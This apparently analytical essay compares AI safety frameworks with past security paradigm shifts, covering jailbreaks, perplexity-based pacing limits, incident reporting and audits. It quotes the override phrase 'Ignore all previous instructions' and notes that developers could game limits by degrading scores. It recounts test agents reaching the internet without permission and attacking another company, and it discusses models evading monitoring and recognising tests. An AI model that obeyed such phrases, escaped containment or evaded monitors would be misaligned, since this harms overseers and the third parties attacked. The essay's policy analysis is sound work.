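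A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. Developers often respond by training the model to refuse that kind of prompt too, but similar prompts still work. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le et al., 2025) compares this to the arms race between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Its main example is the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which it says could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. It traces the weakness to the way a model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string, with no strict boundary between them. Programs written in C have a similar flaw, because an attacker can sometimes get the computer to treat data as instructions. Decades of patches did not end these attacks, and the lasting remedy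 was to use languages that prevent the error, such as Rust. The paper predicts that attackers will keep winning until AI developers find an equally basic remedy. None exists yet for language models, but the prediction understates the value of separate layers such as Anthropic's classifiers, which check requests and answers without relying on the main model to refuse.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

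The newest proxy comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers compare their models, and help set shared safety standards, by how well the models predict text. Suppose a model gives the tokens that really come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Its loss, L, and its perplexity are then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

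perplexity = e^L

If the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A better model has lower loss and perplexity.

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more "transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on the company's own data (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models' alignment to become harder to check. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within it until they can monitor models better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

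OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

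Perplexity does correct one weakness of compute thresholds, because it improves when algorithms do. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from these scores that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A compute limit would miss whatever part of this improvement came from better methods. The sample is small, though, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of the measurement.

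### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't measure much of what makes models capable.

Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan's evidence includes several OpenAI models, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

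| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic worries a limit covering only pretraining would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

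These examples come from a period that favors Kaplan's argument. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved a lot since then, and perplexity now captures more of the progress, though not all of it.

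Developers could also cheat a perplexity limit by deliberately making a capable model predict badly, because a bad score counts as safe. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

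Scores can also differ between companies without any cheating. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If the first model treats the word as one token, its loss is ln 4, or 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, its average loss per token is 0.69, half as large for an equally good prediction. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could put together such a set fairly easily.

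A harder problem is that companies waiting at the limit could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once somebody relaxed or broke the rule. According to Lorica, Anthropic also raised this problem. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would gain some time and give the industry a first standard to improve. They would like it much more if it also restricted research into better methods.

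Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to the danger but harder to apply. Models can often recognise tests, and METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was very imprecise. Perplexity is precise enough to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it would be useful as one of several measures, as long as a good score never exempted a model from the others.

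## What the history predicts for AI safety frameworks

Past changes in security paradigms are a better guide to the order of events than to their timing. The US government took 31 years to replace the network perimeter as its official default, whereas Anthropic has revised its AI safety framework eight times in under three years. But in most of the older cases, experts spotted the weak assumption early, and institutions changed the rules only after visible harm. AI developers and lawmakers will probably follow much of the same sequence, but faster.

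### Six predictions

The likelihoods in the table are rough judgements, because five main cases are too few to calculate them from. "Leading developers" means Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Prediction | Likelihood | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027 and 2028, incidents prompt more major framework revisions than forecasts do | 60% | The leading developers attribute at least as many major revisions to forecasts as to specific incidents |
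| By the end of 2027, at least three leading developers have frameworks that require isolation and monitoring during testing | 70% | Fewer than three do |
| Today's capability tests remain in use as one layer until at least the end of 2028 | 85% | A leading developer releases its most capable model without reporting any tests for dangerous abilities |
| California's SB 53 still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations at the end of 2028 | 65% | California changes or removes the number before then |
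| By the end of 2028, an AI monitoring system causes or misses a serious incident at a leading developer | 75% | No developer, regulator or news outlet has reported one |
| The first audits under Illinois's SB 315 find a safeguard that a company has promised but not applied everywhere it should | 80% | The published audits find no such gap |

Incidents preceded the official changes to perimeter security, MD5 and the hijacking rules, while NIST acted against SHA-1 because of a forecast. The record for AI safety frameworks is mixed so far. OpenAI announced its rewrite soon after the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic rewrote its thresholds because its tests were inconclusive, and Google DeepMind extended its reviews to internal deployment without any known accident. A revision counts as major if it changes a threshold, a required safeguard or the activities that the framework covers. The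 cause of a revision is taken to be the one the developer announces, which makes the prediction harder to confirm because companies dislike admitting that an accident forced them to act.

Protection during testing would resemble zero trust, which moved security checks inside the network. OpenAI has already promised to cover training in its new framework. Legal pressure is weaker. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 applies once a developer has begun training a frontier model, but the public report on a new model is due only before the developer makes the model available to third parties. A company can therefore test a dangerous model for months without adequate isolation and still meet that deadline.

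Firewalls, signatures and passwords have lasted because they are cheap and still help with the easy cases, and capability tests will probably last for the same reason. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to be much use to someone making a virus. The risk is that companies will keep citing good results after the tests have stopped measuring the main danger, as happened with the Orange Book.

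Old payment card rules kept companies buying antivirus software, and contracts kept requiring password expiry after NIST had dropped it. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is in a similar position, because Anthropic now recommends 10^25. Unlike the password rules, however, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions (Morrison Foerster, 2025). This requirement is the main reason the prediction's likelihood is only 65%. A recommendation alone would not refute the prediction, because the legislature would still have to act on it.

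The prediction about monitoring is based on the CrowdStrike outage and the Germanwings crash, in which the newer defence caused harm or made it harder to stop. An AI monitor needs broad access to the systems it watches, and it may share weaknesses with the models it checks, especially if the same company trained both. ISACA, a professional association for security specialists and auditors, describes a similar problem with zero trust. An employee may need only a few systems, but a company's AI assistant may be able to open customer records, legal files and engineering code, and anyone who steals its credentials gets the same access.

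The audit prediction is based on the federal move to zero trust, in which nearly all agencies had complete plans but many lacked a full record of their progress. Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If the findings stay secret, outsiders will not be able to check the prediction.

### Mosca's inequality for a framework

Mosca's inequality, which shows when a switch to new encryption will come too late, also works for AI safety frameworks with some changes. Suppose that one of a framework's assumptions stops being true today. Let N be the time the developer needs to notice, R the time to revise the framework, B the time to build new safeguards, and C the time until the next step in capability makes the gap dangerous. If the developer does these things one after another, it will be too late when

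N + R + B > C

A developer can save time by building safeguards while it is still revising its framework. The safeguards protect people even if the framework doesn't mention them, but outsiders can't hold the developer to a rule it hasn't written down.

Enough dates are public from OpenAI's failure in the summer of 2026 to make a rough calculation. The stale assumption was that models in an isolated test could not do harm outside it. In late May, OpenAI's staff first noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

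| Quantity | From | To | Days | What is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, time until harm | 25 May | 11 July, the attack on Hugging Face | 47 | The start, since the public date is only "late May" |
| N, noticing | 25 May | 18 July, when OpenAI realised its models were responsible | 54 | Both dates, since OpenAI took "about a week" after the attack |
| B, building safeguards | 18 July | 28 August, when OpenAI restarted its largest training run | 41 | The start, and the assumption that the safeguards were ready by the restart |
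| R, revising the framework | 18 July | No new version by 5 December | Over 140 | The start |

Even without the revision, noticing and building took 95 days (54 + 41), about twice the time available. The three steps would have taken more than 235 days if done one after another.

Most of the avoidable delay came from OpenAI not noticing the problem sooner. If it had understood the problem in late May and then taken the same 41 days to build safeguards, it would have finished around 5 July, six days before the attack. It could have stopped the evaluation much sooner. The estimate for B is probably too generous to OpenAI, because a research model still gained limited internet access in September. C is known only in hindsight, and the models may already have been able to attack another company before anyone saw them reach the internet.

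The example also shows that a yearly review would have helped little. If a framework's annual review is equally likely to fall on any day of the year, it has about a 13% chance (47/365) of falling within a particular 47-day period.

A developer has some control over C, unlike the equivalent term in Mosca's inequality. Cryptographers can't postpone the arrival of a quantum computer, but an AI company can pause its own next model, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. A pause gives the company more time to deal with its own models but doesn't slow its rivals.

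### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In ordinary software, the time between a warning and an attack has become very short. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. A developer found the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, it could corrupt the program's memory.

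Nobody had a working attack at the time, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older software. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources. The team has since begun moving towards majority decisions.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported an attack that could let someone take over a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. As with MD5, a theoretical weakness had not been enough to prompt action. The demonstrated attack made the fix the top priority, and the PHP project released it on 21 October, 71 days after the report.

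But 71 days was still slightly too long. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone had tried the attack on an Amazon decoy server on 17 October, four days before the release. It is unclear how that person learned of the flaw. Details began to leak on 20 October, and by about 02:00 UTC the next day, 12 hours before the planned announcement, Amazon was seeing several versions of the attack. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the software company Chainguard then published its patched version more than six hours early. A patch shows attackers what was wrong, and Dusch, who worked on the fixes, says they can now turn one into an attack much faster than before.

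The damage was smaller than many had feared. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Tsai passes on one explanation, that the attacker's requests have to reach the same slot on the server. This is easy on a test machine but hard on a busy website, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order.

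Some attacks succeeded. On 25 October, researchers at the security company Dream found signs of what appeared to be a Chinese campaign, assisted by AI, that had taken over 25 servers, some in a network linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 firewalls rather than 25 servers.

By December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the security field had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this, because the warnings led many organisations to patch their servers or take them offline. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes the limited damage to large web hosts getting fixes early, but also to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. A flaw that was easier to exploit might have caused far more damage under the same schedule.

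WordPress, a program for running websites, had such a flaw in July. Attackers began exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes after the patch came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Searchlight Cyber, the company that found the flaw, says the search took an OpenAI model roughly ten hours and cost about $25. The company says fully developed attacks appeared less than two days after the patch, so the earliest attempts may have been crude.

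For AI safety frameworks, the main lesson is to start designing safeguards before a danger is confirmed. A developer that waits is relying on a delay between confirmation and harm that has almost disappeared in software. The comparison is imperfect, because developers can patch a specific software flaw but not a model's general ability to find such flaws.

### Where the comparison is weakest

In the older cases, rule-makers such as the FAA and NIST mostly did not create the threats they guarded against, such as hijackings and attacks on SHA-1. AI companies develop the dangerous capability, profit from it and decide which safeguards it needs. This gives them a stronger reason than the FAA or NIST had to interpret an unclear result as evidence of safety. But they also know more about the threat than any earlier rule-maker did, and they can stop making it worse.

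The speed of AI development also weakens the comparison. If C is only a few months, even SHA-1's 13-month lag would be too long, and the average lag in the older cases is almost no help in predicting how long AI developers will take. The predictions about what survives in laws and contracts are safer, because legislatures and auditors have sped up much less than AI has.

The most serious objection is that a first failure may not be recoverable. The airlines, software companies and governments in the older cases survived the incidents that forced them to change their rules. An engineered pandemic, or a model that its developers could not shut down, might leave no chance to change them. A history of successful replacements also can't include any failure that destroyed the institutions involved. The tendency to wait for incidents is therefore useful for predicting what will happen, but it would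 be a terrible plan to follow. Developers should treat small failures as seriously as other fields have treated disasters.

AI can also help defenders, which might change the old pattern for the better. Auditors using AI found the PHP flaws before most criminals did, and AI monitors can read far more activity than human staff can. This should shorten the time it takes to notice a problem and perhaps to build a safeguard. Other steps are harder to speed up. After PHP's developers publish source code, companies such as Red Hat must build it into their own products, which must then reach millions of servers. Since July, the PHP security team has also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, compared with 15 confirmed flaws. AI helps sort the reports, but the PHP Foundation says a person still makes every decision.

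Two days after the fix was released, another PHP flaw became public, and it was still unpatched on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Dusch considered it minor by comparison, and administrators could protect themselves by changing a setting.

### The case for established controls

Some security specialists doubt that AI requires a new paradigm. An attacker who uses AI, for example to write phishing emails, still needs a way in, a flaw to exploit, permission to reach valuable data and a route for taking it out. On this view, companies should put most of their effort into familiar measures such as limiting access, dividing up networks and keeping good logs.

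ISACA writes that "there is no way for AI to make zero trust obsolete", provided that companies apply its principles to AI agents as well as people. It recommends short-lived credentials, human approval for sensitive actions, and a separation between recommending an action and carrying it out. An agent could then suggest deleting a customer's record without being able to delete it.

The events of 2026 support this view fairly well. OpenAI already had safeguards that it believes would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. During the PHP emergency, firewall companies prepared rules to protect sites that were slow to patch. In both cases the useful defence already existed, and what mattered was whether people used it in time.

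But established controls cover only part of what a framework is for. They can stop an agent from reaching a server, but they can't show whether a biology test underestimates a model's abilities or how much the model's answers would help a novice. So the argument is strong for isolation and monitoring but weak for capability thresholds.

### Security policies and safety

A different criticism is that frameworks are security policies, and that following one does not show that AI is safe. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) starts from an international standard that defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What counts as tolerable depends on society's values and is judged for the whole system, including the people who use a product and the mistakes they can be expected to make. A security policy divides behaviour into what its owner allows and forbids. Singhal argues that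 the frameworks are security policies because the developer chooses the thresholds, decides which safeguards are sufficient and mostly checks whether the model stays within those limits.

If a thousand companies connect the same model to their payment systems, a single flaw could make all thousand systems fail together, even if the model passed every test in its developer's framework. No test of the model alone would show whether the public would accept that risk. Singhal adds that each new safeguard makes a system more complex and can cause accidents in new ways, which is another reason to expect monitoring to have blind spots.

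The criticism is right that OpenAI's own leaders decide how much risk of the severe harms in its framework is acceptable, even though those harms are a concern for society. The contrast is less convincing as a reason to dismiss frameworks, and Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real risk. The contrast also limits what the older cases can predict. Most of them were defences against attackers, so they help explain how a security policy becomes outdated, but not how much risk from AI people should tolerate.

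### Expiry dates and triggers for review

One remedy is to give each important assumption an expiry date. A developer might state that its test network can contain a particular model and list the failed breakout attempts that support this claim. The claim would lapse after three months, or as soon as the developer trained a stronger model, and testing would stop until someone renewed it. NIST's experience with SHA-1 suggests that such dates work but tend to slip, so someone outside the project should have to approve any extension.

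The state laws contain only a weak version of this. SB 53 requires large developers to update their frameworks every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains, but an annual update can leave an old assumption in place if nobody has written it down. The EU's Code of Practice (July 2025 text) is stricter. Companies that sign it must reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe it is no longer adequate. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far, and state the assumptions behind that estimate. This amounts to an estimate of C, though it may be wrong.

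The Code's early review depends on the company recognising that its framework has become inadequate, which OpenAI was slow to do. Specific triggers would leave less room for interpretation. A framework could require a review within a week if, for example, a model reaches the internet without permission or passes nearly all the tests in one area. Brundage and colleagues propose combining such reviews with automated monitoring of things that change quickly and occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. This seems better than a yearly review alone, because a model can change overnight.

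### Outside audits

California and New York do not require independent audits. Earlier California proposals would have required them, but legislators left that requirement out of SB 53, according to the law firm Steptoe. Illinois will be the first state to require them. The EU Code generally requires signatories to use independent evaluators as well as run their own tests, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

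Older cases show two ways an audit can fail. The first is that companies can look for a lenient auditor, as they could with laboratories under the Common Criteria. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits, and setting up a body to supervise auditors. The second is that auditors can depend too much on information from the companies they audit. Of the four levels of assurance Brundage and colleagues describe, the lowest matches the best current practice and the top two are not yet feasible, so the first legally required audits will probably still rely heavily on such information.

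An auditor can also confirm that a company follows its policy when the policy itself is bad. If the framework assumes that models under test are harmless, an audit against that framework may miss harm they could cause during testing. Auditors therefore need the freedom to choose some of their own tests and criteria, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. That freedom is probably more valuable than a more detailed check of the company's paperwork.

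### Incident reports

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The EU Code allows two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Reporting within even the shortest of these deadlines would not stop an attack that begins within 90 minutes, but it can warn other developers that an assumption they share has failed. For that purpose, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Singhal points out that SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents that reached the internet in May 2026 had not yet harmed anyone, so OpenAI might not have had to report them.

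Reports of near misses would fill this gap. The Mozambican crash had revealed the danger of a locked cockpit 16 months before the Germanwings crash. If developers had to report any unexplained escape from a test within 15 days, regulators could have heard about OpenAI's agents by about 9 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. They would still have needed staff able to recognise the danger and the power to act.
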